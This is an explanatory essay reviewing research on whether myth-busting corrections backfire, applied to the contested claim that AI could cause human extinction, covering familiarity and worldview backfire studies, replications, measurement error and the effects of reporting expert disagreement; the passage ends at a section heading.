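# Does calling a risk claim a myth backfire when experts disagree about it?

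## What does calling a claim a myth assert, and what would count as backfiring?

In myth-busting, a writer tries to correct a mistaken belief by stating the claim, labeling it false or a myth, and usually supplying a fact to replace it. Health campaigners do this with false claims about vaccines, and science writers with folklore such as the belief that lightning never strikes the same place twice. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) also use the format, and some of the claims they label as myths are forecasts of catastrophe on which qualified people disagree. Psychologists once worried that the format could backfire by leaving readers believing a claim more firmly than before. Their experiments generally use claims already known to be false, which leaves open what happens when the claim is a disputed forecast.

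A writer who publishes the invented item "Myth: AI will wipe out humanity. Fact: AI is a tool, and people decide what it does" asserts that AI will not wipe out humanity. By choosing the word "myth" over "error", the writer also asserts that many people believe it will, and by settling the question in one line, the writer claims to be in a position to know. Banton makes all three assertions openly in *AI for Everyone*. The subtitle refers to "The Biggest AI Myths People Still Believe", one of the myths is that AI will develop intelligence beyond human control and dominate the world, and Banton gives the verdicts "as someone who works in AI". Working in AI is a weak credential for this verdict, because people who work in AI give widely different answers in surveys.

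Some of the three assertions can be true when others are false. A writer may be right that humanity will survive AI but have no way of knowing it, and a reader may agree with the conclusion but think less of the writer for stating it as fact. The replacement fact in the invented item is also weak because it describes present systems, while the supposed myth concerns future ones, so both could be true.

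### Correction, continued influence and backfire

Researchers commonly use *misinformation* to mean any false or inaccurate information, whatever its source or intent, as in *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* (2026). *The importance of epistemology for the study of misinformation* (Uscinski, Littrell and Klofstad, 2024) lists wider definitions, which include claims that are true but misleading and claims that show signs of manipulation. Under a wide definition, a critic can call an AI forecast misinformation without showing that it is false.

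*Debunking* means correcting a false claim after people have met it. *Fluid intelligence but not need for cognition is associated with attitude change* (2024) summarises research finding that a correction usually weakens the claim's effect without removing it. Psychologists call the remaining effect the *continued influence effect*, in which people keep using a claim in their reasoning after accepting that it was wrong. Researchers usually test for it with an invented story. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness* (2022) describes a standard one about a warehouse fire. Participants read that carelessly stored flammable liquids caused the fire, and then read that this was wrong. When the experimenter later asks what could have caused the explosions during the fire, participants often still point to the liquids, even though they remember the details of the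 story well enough.

In *Searching for the Backfire Effect*, Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer (2020) reserve the term *backfire effect* for corrections that raise belief in the false claim above a baseline, either what the same people believed beforehand or what an uncorrected group believes. This excludes continued influence, in which people still rely partly on a false claim after a correction has reduced their belief in it. It also excludes belief regression, in which people accept a correction and later drift back toward their earlier belief. Researchers have proposed two mechanisms for backfire. In *familiarity backfire*, repeating a claim to correct it supposedly makes it feel familiar and therefore true. In *worldview backfire*, people supposedly defend a belief tied to their identity or politics. Swire-Thompson and colleagues doubt that either effect is robust, and Skeptical Science's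 *The Debunking Handbook 2020* tells practitioners that backfire occurs only occasionally.

The strict definition excludes several studies that other researchers cite as evidence of backfire. Two of them compared how often people misremembered false statements as true with how often they misremembered true statements as false. The asymmetry they found may be real, but without a baseline it cannot show that a correction did more harm than saying nothing would have. Another frequently cited study consisted of interviews and did not measure belief change.

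### Four outcomes that go by one name

Some papers use "backfire" more loosely, for outcomes other than a rise in belief in a corrected claim. *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment* applies it to climate messages that have the opposite of their intended effect, such as widening political polarisation. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* (2026), which tested short videos warning people about manipulative techniques, uses it for outcomes including poorer judgement of harmless content, lower confidence in spotting manipulation, and greater willingness to share some manipulative posts.

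For the AI item, it helps to put numbers on the possibilities. Suppose that a reader gives human extinction from AI a 12% chance, and suppose, purely for the example, that the evidence supports 10%. She reads the myth/fact item. Any of the following might then happen, and people could describe each of them as the item backfiring:

- **Belief rises.** She now says 20%. This alone is a backfire effect in the strict sense.
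- **Belief does not move.** She still says 12%. The writer has failed to persuade her and has done her estimate no damage.
- **Trust falls.** She takes the writer less seriously from now on, perhaps on settled matters too. This can accompany any change in her estimate, or none.
- **Belief overshoots.** She now says 0%. Her belief moved as the writer intended, but she began 2 points from what the evidence supports and has ended 10 points away.

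Ordinary measures miss the overshoot. An experimenter who scores falling belief as success would record this reader as the best result in the sample.

A rise in belief is also hard to establish because people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a less extreme one when asked again, whatever they read in between. This is called regression to the mean. Swire-Thompson and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment by Horne and others, who measured the vaccine attitudes of 315 adults before and after they read a correction of the claim that vaccines cause autism, information about disease risks or an unrelated text. Participants who began with the most favourable attitudes to vaccines became less favourable, which Horne's team attributed to regression to the mean. Tests of myth-busting on AI risk would face the same problem, since a reader whose first estimate is near 0% can hardly move anywhere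 but up. A sound test would need estimates from before and after the reading, and a comparison group that reads something irrelevant.

### Four kinds of claim

Whether a reader can overshoot depends on the claim. Some claims are *settled and false*, such as the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. Readers can't overshoot on such a claim because 0% is the correct level of belief, and "myth" is an accurate label for it.

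Others are *settled and very improbable*. Astronomers broadly agree that an asteroid is extremely unlikely to end civilisation this century, but that the chance is above zero. Someone who calls the asteroid a myth is treating that tiny chance as zero. This does little harm in most conversations, but it would be a poor basis for deciding whether to fund telescopes.

A third group of claims is *contested in probability*, meaning that qualified people who know the evidence give substantially different probabilities. A claim of this kind about a possible harm is a *contested risk claim*, such as the claim that AI will cause human extinction. Presenting experts as agreed on such a claim is the error of *overstated consensus*. The reverse error, *false balance*, is giving two views equal standing when evidence or expert opinion strongly favours one.

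Finally, people may dispute a claim because they *weigh harms differently*. The Batch's *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, a letter in an AI newsletter, grants that extinction is a matter of likelihood and calls it unlikely. It complains that the warnings scare young people away from the field. Someone else could accept the same low probability but consider a small chance of extinction far more serious than a loss of recruits, and better forecasts would not resolve that disagreement.

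The sorting applies to individual claims, since the claims within a subject rarely all belong in one group. *Misinformation Mistakes*, a guest post on the philosophy site Daily Nous, gives climate change and Covid-19 as examples. Both subjects rest on well-established propositions, such as that carbon dioxide traps heat, but people who talk about misinformation often treat further, less certain claims as equally certain.

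*AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, treats the risk of human extinction from AI as a settled falsehood. It calls the threat "nonsense with no basis in fact" and supports this with a list of failed alarms, including a 1964 prediction of an age of famine and claims in the early 1970s that the earth could not sustain 4 billion people. A record of failed alarms is a fair reason to start with a low estimate, but concluding that the threat has "no basis in fact" would require looking at the particular case. The list is also skewed, because nobody would be left to add a correct forecast of human extinction.

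### "Will", "could" and "deserves attention now"

Much of the confusion over myth verdicts comes from verbs such as "could" and "won't". In 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left the AI company Anthropic, wrote that people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Hiltzik (2026) replied to the alarm that followed in *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own*. Coxon's "could" and the headline's "won't" are compatible in their everyday senses, because a person who gives the event a 5% chance can accept both.

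A critic can refute "AI will kill everyone by 2030" by showing that the outcome is well short of certain. Refuting "AI could kill everyone by 2030" requires showing that every route to that outcome is closed, or so nearly closed that the remaining probability is negligible. Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* addresses this harder question, and its subheading reads that extinction "wouldn't be that easy". That difficulty makes extinction less likely but doesn't rule it out. The subheading also describes many people as believing that AI "will" cause extinction, while the article reports on researchers who call extinction plausible and who signed a statement making the risk "a global priority".

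That statement is of yet another type, because "deserves attention now" is a judgement about what to do. A simple version of the reasoning compares cost with expected benefit. Let *p* be the probability of the catastrophe, *L* the loss if it happens, *r* the share of the risk that early work would remove, and *c* the cost of that work. The work is worth doing if

*p* × *L* × *r* > *c*.

Calling a claim a myth is a judgment only about *p*. Someone could refute the claim despite a high *p* by showing that early work achieves nothing, or defend it despite a low *p* by pointing out that *L* is large.

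The disagreement is also about timing. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) defends early research without assuming that human-level AI is near. Its writer expected such AI later than AI scientists tended to, but wanted work to begin anyway because making it safe would probably take several decades of research and coordination. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* instead proposes checkpoints along any path to extinction, as red flags that would help people see when the risk had become pressing enough to prioritise. A *crux* here, meaning a question whose answer would change a disputant's view, is whether the time between a visible red flag and the danger would be longer than the time needed to prepare. Knowing that AI will not kill everyone this decade does not help answer that question.

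### Why experiments use claims with a known answer

Debunking researchers have good reason to avoid questions on which experts disagree. In the warehouse story, the experimenter decides what caused the fire, and in a vaccine study, medical evidence provides the answer. The experimenter therefore knows beforehand which change in belief counts as an improvement and can replace the false claim with a true one.

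Neither condition holds for AI extinction. An experimenter can still measure whether belief rises and whether trust falls, because those measurements do not depend on who is right. But to detect an overshoot, she would have to know what the evidence supports, and experts disagree about that. Comparing readers' estimates with the spread of expert estimates would test agreement with experts rather than accuracy. A myth-buster also usually has no replacement fact to offer against a forecast, only another forecast. Readers who look up the autism claim find medical bodies in agreement, while readers who look up AI extinction soon find researchers who take it seriously, and may then reconsider their opinion of the writer. That last step is a conjecture, and the standard experiments were not designed to test it.

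Uscinski and colleagues argue more broadly that misinformation research has no reliable method for deciding what is true and often relies on fact-checkers or an apparent consensus instead. Their claim that nobody would believe something unambiguously false goes too far, because people often believe things that have been refuted, in many cases because they haven't seen the refutation. But their warning about deciding what is true is sound for forecasts. They also cite evidence that some training in spotting falsehoods makes people more hesitant to believe any claim, including true ones. In an experiment that tested only false claims, this general doubt would look like success.

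### Can a fact-checker rule on a prediction?

Political scientists and communication scholars had already argued over this in the journal *Critical Review*. In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, Uscinski and Butler (2013) objected to several habits of political fact-checkers, such as treating a statement containing several facts as a single fact and rating "predictions of events yet to occur" as accurate or inaccurate. They thought these habits reflected an assumption that facts are unambiguous and that anyone who departs from the checker's version must therefore be lying.

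Michelle Amazeen replied to Uscinski and Butler two years later. In *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* (2015), she argued that they drew examples from outlets that do not check facts regularly or consistently, and that they generalised from anecdotes they had not quantified. She also presented a study in which fact-checkers were highly consistent with one another. Uscinski answered in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)* (2015) that agreement does not establish accuracy, since checkers might agree because they share a political bias. He added that she had ignored the difference between verifiable facts and unverifiable claims about the future.

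Uscinski has the stronger argument about predictions. Agreement between fact-checkers shows that they apply similar standards, but it doesn't show that a forecast they both rate false will turn out to be wrong. Their consistency may also depend on the material they check. Poynter (2017) contrasted Amazeen's figures, which came from checks of television advertisements, with a later comparison in which PolitiFact and the Washington Post's Fact Checker sometimes gave the same claim different middling ratings. The Post's Glenn Kessler blamed a "fuzzy line" between neighbouring grades.

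This does not mean that fact-checking should stop, and the profession already accepts in principle that forecasts can't be fact-checked. Haas, who spent a semester at PolitiFact in 2018, describes the working rule in *RJI Student Innovation Fellow finds fact checking trickier than anticipated*: "Opinions don't work. Neither do predictions." Under PolitiFact's own principles, its staff consider whether a statement rests on a verifiable fact. In *Anatomy of a Fact Check*, Graves (2017), who observed fact-checkers at work, defends their routines as a practical way of establishing facts in value-laden debates. Critics reply that fact-checkers don't always follow the rule. A commentary from the American Enterprise Institute objects to PolitiFact's "mostly false" rating of Donald Trump's claim to have stopped six wars, on the ground that nobody can establish what would have happened without him.

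The listings on PolitiFact's *Artificial intelligence* page show how the rule applies to borderline claims. In August 2026 PolitiFact gave "Half True" to a Florida politician's claim that a state bill "ensures that utility rates will not go up due to data centers". That claim combines the bill's provisions, which anyone can read, with a forecast about rates. In September PolitiFact gave "False" to Trump's remark that the people who had warned of climate change and promoted the "Russia hoax" were now "saying that AI is going to kill us all". PolitiFact was rating the claim about who had issued the warnings and did not rate whether the warnings are right.

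## Does repeating a myth in order to correct it make people believe it more?

Repeating a myth in order to correct it usually does not make people believe it more. For about a decade, psychologists warned that readers might remember the myth and forget the correction. Later experiments, some run by people who had given that warning, mostly found that a correction either lowered belief in the myth or left it about the same as it would have been without the correction. The exceptions are few and hard to reproduce. One involves readers who doubt the correction, so it matters for claims on which experts disagree.

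### How the worry arose

Repetition makes claims more believable, which psychologists call the *illusory truth effect*. In 1945 Allport and Lepkin found that the strongest predictor of belief in a wartime rumour was repetition. *Metacognitive Experiences and the Intricacies of Setting People Straight* (Schwarz et al., 2007) lists later experiments with similar results for trivia and advertising. A familiar claim feels like something many people have said, and what many people say is often true, so familiarity is a reasonable guide for someone with no better evidence.

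A correction could make a claim more believable by making it familiar. Suppose a man reads that shark cartilage helps arthritis, followed by the word "false". Later he will recognise the claim quickly and automatically, but recalling where he read it and what the verdict was takes effort, and those details fade sooner than the familiarity. After a few days he may find the claim familiar, forget the verdict, and conclude that there is probably some truth in it. Older people should be more prone to this, because ageing weakens memory for context far more than it weakens familiarity.

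Skurnik, Yoon and colleagues (2005), in *How Warnings about False Claims Become Recommendations*, tested the idea on 32 people aged 18 to 25 and 32 people aged 71 to 86. Participants saw health claims on a screen, each followed by the word "true" or "false". Some claims appeared once and others three times. Half an hour or three days later, participants saw the claims again, mixed with new ones, and marked each as true, false or new. After half an hour, the older group called 28% of the "false" claims true if they had seen them once, but only 17% if they had seen them three times. After three days, repetition had the opposite effect, and they called just under 30% true if they had seen them once and 40% if they had seen them three times.

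The study that did most to spread this worry tested a real flyer, "Facts & Myths", about flu vaccination from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). It listed myths such as "The side effects are worse than the flu". Schwarz and colleagues describe an experiment in which some participants read this flyer, others read a version containing only the facts, and a control group read neither. Participants who answered questions immediately after reading the myths mistook 4% of them for facts. Those who answered half an hour later mistook 15%, while errors about the facts stayed at 2%. The delayed group also had a less favorable view of the vaccine than the control group and were less inclined to get it. The facts-only version improved both attitudes and intentions.

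Schwarz and colleagues concluded that campaigners should usually leave the myth out and repeat the facts. They also worried that people would attribute the myth to whoever had debunked it. Their example is an internet rumour about flesh-eating bananas. Some people came to attribute the rumour to the CDC and the Los Angeles Times, which had both tried to refute it.

Cook and Lewandowsky, in *The Debunking Handbook Part 2* (2011), described the flyer experiment, declared that "the backfire effect is real", and advised communicators in every field to avoid any mention of the myth where possible. For the flyer, they cited the 2005 paper on older adults, which reports a different experiment. The flyer study itself remained unpublished. *Going with the Grain of Cognition* (2016), a review for vaccine campaigners, overstated the result by reporting that "most people" had trouble telling the flyer's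 myths from its facts after half an hour, although the participants had wrongly accepted only 15% of the myths. That same year Schwarz, Newman and Leach, in *Making the truth stick & the myths fade*, still warned against myth-versus-fact articles.

### Why the early evidence was weak

The 2005 experiment had no baseline, so nobody knows what share of the claims the older participants would have called true without having seen them before. The researchers chose claims that were neither obviously true nor obviously false, so that share could easily have been 40% or more.

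Swire, Ecker and Lewandowsky (2017), in *The Role of Familiarity in Correcting Inaccurate Information*, point out that Skurnik's team used only true claims, to avoid teaching people false things about their health, and arbitrarily labelled half of them "false". Some participants may have distrusted those labels. An older participant who called such a claim true three days later was counted as wrong, even though the claim was true.

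The flyer study is better evidence because it compared the attitudes of people who read the myths with those of people who read nothing. But the 15% figure has the same gap as the 2005 results, because there is no published figure for how many of the myths people accepted without seeing the flyer. People also hold strong views on vaccination, so attitudes might have dropped because readers resisted the message rather than because the myths had become familiar.

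A later study with the same flyer found the opposite. According to Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020), in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, Cameron and others tested people's knowledge of the flu vaccine before they read one of several flyers and again a week later. Every flyer reduced misconceptions, with the myths-and-facts version reducing them most and the version that avoided the myths reducing them least.

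### Experiments built to produce familiarity backfire

Swire, Ecker and Lewandowsky designed experiments in which a myth's familiarity should outweigh its correction. Participants rated their belief in 20 common myths and 20 facts from 0 to 10, then read either a brief verdict on each claim or a verdict with a few sentences of explanation. The brief version repeated the claim twice more, which should have made it very familiar. In one experiment, 93 students rated the claims again straight away, after half an hour or after a week. In another, 109 people aged 50 to 87 did the same, with some waiting three weeks.

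Belief in the myths fell after the correction and then rose again, but after three weeks it was still below its starting level. Belief in the facts held steady over the first week. The theory of familiarity predicts this difference. When people half remember a claim, its familiarity inclines them to believe it, which leads to the right answer for a fact but the wrong one for a myth. So familiarity seems to weaken corrections over time, but not to make people believe the myths more than they did before.

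Among the students, belief in one of the 20 myths, that cancer screening is greatly beneficial, had risen slightly a week after a brief correction, from 5.04 to 5.33. With 20 myths, a small rise in one could easily be chance. The screening claim is also less clearly false than most claims in such experiments, since specialists disagree about how much good particular screening programmes do.

The participants had already heard most of these myths, so one more mention could add little familiarity. Correcting a claim that is new to the reader is a harder test, and it matches the situation of someone who first hears of an obscure AI disaster scenario from an article dismissing it. Ecker and colleagues ran three experiments on such corrections, with 1,718 participants in total. They chose claims that hardly anyone had heard and kept the corrections as brief as possible, showing only the claim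 with the word "FALSE" and a red cross. A week later, they asked participants how much they agreed with statements that would follow if the claims were true, such as that Facebook was investing money in promoting inoffensive language. A control group answered the same questions without having seen the claims or the corrections.

In the third experiment, participants also had to remember a pattern of dots while reading, so that some would take in the correction less well. The table shows their average agreement, on a scale from 0 to 10, with reasoning based on the false claims.

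| Experiment | Participants | Control group | Saw only the corrections, a week earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 371 | 5.06 | 5.40 |
| 2 | 939 | 5.01 | 4.99 |
| 3, easy dot pattern | 408 in the whole experiment | 5.11 | 4.74 |
| 3, hard dot pattern | (same experiment) | 5.11 | 5.08 |

The first experiment produced a small backfire, but only on these indirect questions. When the researchers asked directly how true the claims were, the two groups gave almost identical answers. The backfire did not appear in a larger repeat of the experiment, and the corrections reduced false reasoning when participants had the easy dot pattern. Pooling the three experiments, Ecker and colleagues calculated that their data on reasoning were about nine times more likely if corrections had no effect after a week than if they had one.

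In the second experiment, people who answered right after reading the corrections scored 3.65, far below the control group's 5.01, but the difference had disappeared a week later. Labeling an unfamiliar claim "false" without explanation probably does no lasting harm to readers' beliefs, but any benefit may also be temporary.

### A vaccine study that did not replicate

The best published evidence for familiarity backfire came from Pluviano, Watt and Della Sala (2017), in *Misinformation lingers in memory*. They split 120 people into four groups. One read vaccine myths paired with facts, one saw charts comparing the risks of diseases with those of vaccines, one saw photographs of sick unvaccinated children, and a control group read unrelated health advice. After a week, people who had read the myths and facts believed more strongly than the control group that vaccines cause autism and serious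 side effects, and were less willing to vaccinate a future child.

In *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson (2023) repeated the study with the original materials and 380 people in the United Kingdom. They asked seven questions about each outcome, whereas the original analysis used one, and they measured some of the beliefs beforehand. They also added a group who saw ten myths labelled as myths, with no facts to replace them. If familiarity causes backfire, this group should have shown the largest effect.

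None of the groups held stronger false beliefs than the control group, either immediately or a week later. Immediately after reading, the myths-and-facts group was less worried about side effects and less likely to believe in the autism link than the control group. A week later, these differences were smaller and no longer statistically reliable. The third of participants with the strongest concerns about vaccines showed no backfire either. The replication was not large enough to rule out very small effects, and Pluviano's participants came partly from Italy, where vaccine hesitancy was relatively high at the time. Still, the replication was larger and had better measurements than Pluviano's study, and it found no backfire even among people who saw only the myths.

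### Why some people always seem to move the wrong way

People rarely give exactly the same answer twice, so in almost any experiment some participants rate the myth higher after a correction than before it. Their higher ratings alone don't show that the correction backfired.

Suppose that a correction lowers everyone's true belief by exactly 1 point. Each person gives one rating before the correction and one after it, and each rating misses the person's true belief by a random, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The change the experimenter sees is then

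measured change = −1 + (second error − first error).

The errors are independent, so their variances add, and the difference between them has a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41 points. A participant appears to believe the myth more after the correction whenever that difference is greater than 1 point, which is 1 ÷ 1.41 ≈ 0.71 standard deviations above its average of zero. This happens for about 24% of participants, even though the correction worked on all of them.

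Averaging four questions with independent errors would reduce the standard deviation of each rating to 0.5 points and the share of apparent backfires to about 8%. A control group helps even more. Among people who read nothing and whose true beliefs do not change, half would appear to believe the myth more, so an apparent backfire rate of 24% in the corrected group is a sign that the correction worked.

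Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022), in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, found much the same thing in real answers. They tested 21 false claims on 388 people and then on another 532, correcting the claims for about half of each sample and asking everyone again three weeks later. In the first experiment, belief ratings rose by at least 2 points on a scale from 0 to 10 for 13% of the people who had read corrections and 24% of those who had not. Such rises were also more common without a correction in the second experiment. No claim had significantly more of these rises among corrected people than among uncorrected people.

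Some claims produced many more rises in belief than others. These tended to be claims on which people gave inconsistent answers even without a correction, and that inconsistency accounted for 37% of the variation between claims in one experiment and 53% in the other. Novel claims also produced more rises, but people answer questions about them inconsistently, so the two explanations are hard to separate. An earlier review by some of the same researchers found that 81% of reported backfire effects came from studies that measured belief with a single question.

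In the vaccine replication, 20% of the control group expressed more concern about vaccines immediately after reading than they had a few minutes earlier, although they had read only tips on matters such as avoiding medical errors. In the group that read myths and facts, 5% expressed more concern.

Even careful participants may answer inconsistently. Swire-Thompson and colleagues note that some people may not have a settled opinion to report. Many people probably have no settled opinion about the chance of human extinction from AI, since most have never had to estimate it.

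### Do people dig in to defend their politics?

Worldview backfire has a similar history. In a 2010 study, Nyhan and Reifler gave people mock news stories about politics, some of which included a correction. Conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion became more likely to believe that it did. Wood and Porter then looked for the effect on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 participants, and in 2019 they reported finding it on none of them.

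Swire-Thompson and colleagues borrowed some of Wood and Porter's items because they had been chosen to provoke people. Belief was no more likely to rise for claims that participants considered important or believed strongly than for other claims. The researchers note that, to their knowledge, worldview backfire has appeared only in subgroups, and that the subgroups differ from study to study. Researchers who divide their participants in enough ways will eventually find a group that moved in the wrong direction by chance.

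A correction can weaken belief in a myth and still fail at its purpose. In a 2014 experiment by Nyhan and others, parents who read a CDC correction became less likely to believe that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. But the parents who had been most hostile to vaccines also became less willing to vaccinate, which the experiment would have missed if it had measured only belief. Perhaps these parents gave up one objection and looked for others.

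### Does it matter how the correction is arranged?

Even if mentioning the myth is mostly safe, a writer still has to decide where to put it. One argument for stating the myth first is that people tend to remember best what they read last, which would then be the fact. But readers also interpret what they read in light of what came before, which is a reason to open with the fact. Some communicators recommend a "truth sandwich", which states the fact, mentions the myth and then returns to the fact.

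Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues (2021), in *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation*, compared ways of arranging myth and fact in four experiments. The first involved 588 Americans who had read an article in which contrarian scientists disputed the human causes of global warming. Their general views about the climate did not depend on whether the correction put the myth first, put the fact first or left the myth out. Order also made no difference to the climate views of 1,002 students on an online course about climate denial, who watched video lectures that put either the myth or the fact first. The other two experiments used short texts on subjects such as alcohol, hypnotism and the flu. Among 99 people tested straight after reading, every format lowered belief in the myths by a similar amount. Among 197 students tested one or three weeks later, putting the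 myth first worked slightly better than putting the fact first, but the difference between formats was about a tenth as large as the difference between getting a correction and getting none.

The one exception favoured starting with the fact, which was that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. In the first experiment, participants who read the myth first later estimated this agreement at 77%, compared with 89% for those who read the fact first and 88% for those who never saw the myth. Swire-Thompson's team suggest that a short, surprising fact like this may benefit from coming first, though the result rests on a single question. Writers on AI extinction have no comparable figure to start with.

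These experiments did not test a truth sandwich, but since neither order is reliably better than the other, there is little reason to expect much from combining them. *COVID-19 myth-busting* (2022) tested three health campaign formats on a representative sample in the United Kingdom: the myth posed as a question and then answered, the fact alone, and the fact followed by the myth. All three lowered agreement with the myths.

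Adding an explanation improves a correction more than changing its layout does. In the experiments by Swire and colleagues, a few sentences on why a myth was wrong, or where it had come from, lowered belief more than only saying it was false. The advantage grew over time, although not for people over 65. In the vaccine replication, one group saw the myths with facts and another saw them with only the label. Only the group that saw the facts did reliably better than the control group.

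Mentioning the myth may even help the explanation work. *Memory and belief updating following complete and partial reminders of fake news* (2024) argues that a reader who has the old claim and the new information in mind together notices that they conflict, stores them together, and can later recall that one replaced the other. *Misinformation reminders enhance belief updating and memory for corrections* (2025), which tracked where people looked as they read, found that reminding them of the false claim made their beliefs more accurate and improved their memory of the correction. Ecker's team therefore advise mentioning the myth only once, because further repetition just makes it more familiar.

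Even good corrections may achieve less with scientific subjects than these experiments suggest. *A meta-analysis of correction effects in science-relevant misinformation* (Chan and Albarracín, 2023) pooled 205 results from about 61,000 people. On average, corrections reduced belief by about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the uncertainty range included zero. Corrections worked better when they were detailed, when the subject was not politically polarised, and when people had probably heard both sides already. An average this close to zero indicates a failure to persuade rather than a backfire.

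### Does the label itself change belief?

Writers who call a claim a myth usually also give a reason, so it is hard to tell how much the word itself affects belief. Experiments on other labels suggest it may have little effect. In *Some Dare Call It Conspiracy*, Michael Wood (2016) varied whether people saw a claim described as a "conspiracy theory" or in milder terms, such as an allegation of corruption. The harsher description did not make them believe the claim any less, so using the phrase to discredit an idea may not work.

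Labels that report a verdict do somewhat better. *Real Solutions for Fake News?* (Clayton et al., 2020) tested the tags "Disputed" and "Rated false" on false headlines of the kind that circulates on Facebook. Both tags made people think the headlines were less accurate, and "Rated false" had the larger effect. The label "myth" partly reports that somebody has checked the claim and reached a conclusion, as "Rated false" does, and partly expresses the writer's opinion of the people who believe it, as "conspiracy theory" mostly does.

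The label "Disputed" accurately describes the claim that AI could cause human extinction, though it understates what is wrong with a false headline. Readers in Clayton's experiment evidently treated the word as a reason to believe less, and they might do the same with a contested forecast, even if the writer meant only that experts disagree. Swire-Thompson's team also cite research on the *implied truth effect*, in which marking some false claims as false makes people more inclined to believe unmarked ones. A later section covers damage to belief in true claims.

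### Readers who doubt the correction

People generally assume that a writer has some reason for raising a subject, so a denial of something nobody has suggested sounds odd and may arouse suspicion. An experiment by Autry and Duarte (2021) found backfire when people read a denial of a claim they had not met before. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* (2023) proposes that the oddness of those denials explains the result. Its experiments used more natural corrections and found backfire only among people who were sceptical of the correction, and only in their open-ended answers, not in their ratings. One inconsistent result is weak evidence, and given the history of this subject, it would be unwise to base advice on it. But scepticism about the correction is a more plausible cause of backfire than familiarity with the claim, because someone who rejects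 the denial is left with only the claim.

In their 2022 experiments, Swire-Thompson and colleagues corrected the myth that Marmite, the British yeast spread, contains meat, a correction few readers should doubt. They also corrected more debatable claims, such as that the gender pay gap comes from women being paid less for the same job. They used data from 25 countries to correct that claim. Some readers will have had arguments ready against the correction, yet it did not raise belief in the claim either. This is only modest reassurance for anyone who calls a forecast about AI a myth, because the researchers could cite figures on the pay gap, and someone correcting a forecast usually can't.

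A rise in belief would not always be a mistake. A reader who first encounters the idea that AI might cause human extinction in an article calling it a myth learns that some people believe it. If she looks further, she learns that some of them are AI researchers. Moving from no opinion to a 3% estimate would count as backfire even by the strict definition. Such a shift would be an error for a claim about Marmite, but it could be a sensible response to learning that qualified people take a contested risk seriously.

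Ecker and colleagues also raise the possibility that a correction can influence how people think about an issue even when they believe the correction, though their experiments did not test this. A government official who says there are "no plans for a carbon tax" may convince listeners that no tax is coming but leave them thinking of climate policy as a matter of taxes. Similarly, an article could convince readers that AI will not exterminate humanity but leave them thinking of extinction as the only AI risk worth discussing. Asking readers whether they believe the myth would not reveal this effect.

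## How do people react when they are told that experts disagree?

A writer can say that experts disagree about a contested risk claim instead of calling it a myth. Readers then usually see the claim as less certain and often trust it a little less. How much less depends on how the writer expresses the uncertainty and what readers already believed. Some loss of trust is reasonable, because a disputed claim deserves less confidence than one that experts accept.

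### Disagreement compared with other kinds of uncertainty

*A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) covers 48 publications reporting 68 experiments with 38,947 participants. In each experiment, some people read a scientific message that expressed uncertainty and others read a version that did not. Gustafson and Rice sorted the messages by four types of uncertainty. *Consensus uncertainty* is disagreement among experts or studies. *Technical uncertainty* is a range, a probability or a margin of error. *Deficient uncertainty* is a known gap in the evidence, and *scientific uncertainty* is the general possibility that later research will change current conclusions.

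The table gives an invented example of each type and the number of publications in which Gustafson and Rice report negative or positive effects overall. They define a negative effect as a drop in people's belief in the message, its credibility or their intention to follow its advice. Some publications count more than once because they tested several types or measured several outcomes.

| Type | Example | Negative effects | Positive effects |
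|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | "Oceanographers disagree about how far the sea will rise." | 17 | 0 |
| Deficient | "Nobody has measured how fast this glacier is melting." | 7 | 6 |
| Technical | "The sea will rise by 7 to 15 cm." | 0 | 7 |
| Scientific | "This is today's best estimate, but new research may change it." | 1 | 2 |

Gustafson and Rice suggest several reasons why disagreement stands out from other types of uncertainty. People may dislike conflict more than vagueness. They may also form their own view by averaging what experts think, so hearing about dissenters lowers the average. Disagreement is also the only type that gives people direct evidence against a claim, since it implies that a qualified person has examined the claim and rejected it.

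The count makes reporting disagreement look more harmful than it is. For seven of the 17 publications, the only overall negative effect Gustafson and Rice list is that readers thought scientists were less certain, or felt less certain themselves. Someone who reads that scientists disagree and concludes that the science is uncertain has understood the message. Several of the other publications concerned vaccines, where a report of disagreement can mislead people about a settled question. The next section discusses that problem.

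The zeros in the table also oversimplify the findings. Gustafson and Rice's own list includes a 1995 publication by Johnson and Slovic in which technical uncertainty raised trust but lowered perceived expertise, and a 2006 experiment on electromagnetic fields in which disagreement improved people's view of the state of scientific knowledge. Many of the experiments were small, and they covered different topics, so differences between types of uncertainty could partly be due to differences between topics.

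Experiments that directly compare several types of uncertainty are more informative. In 2019, Gustafson and Rice ran one with 2,214 participants, comparing disagreement among experts with three other types. Disagreement had some negative effects when the topic was climate change, but none when it was the labelling of genetically modified food or the hazards of machinery. The other three types had no significant effects for any topic.

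Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making*, compared expert disagreement with missing data as reasons for uncertainty. In April 2020 they told 1,942 people in the United Kingdom that an estimated 8 of every 100 people who tested positive for COVID-19 would die. Some participants also read that the quality of the evidence was uncertain because experts disagreed, and others that it was uncertain because there was too little data. Both statements lowered trust in the figure by about a quarter of a standard deviation and made people less inclined to base decisions on it. The two reasons had almost the same effect, and a later experiment again found no difference between them. But participants read only a few words about the disagreement, with no rival figures or named opponents, so a vivid public dispute might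 have a larger effect.

### Would people rather have vague experts or conflicting ones?

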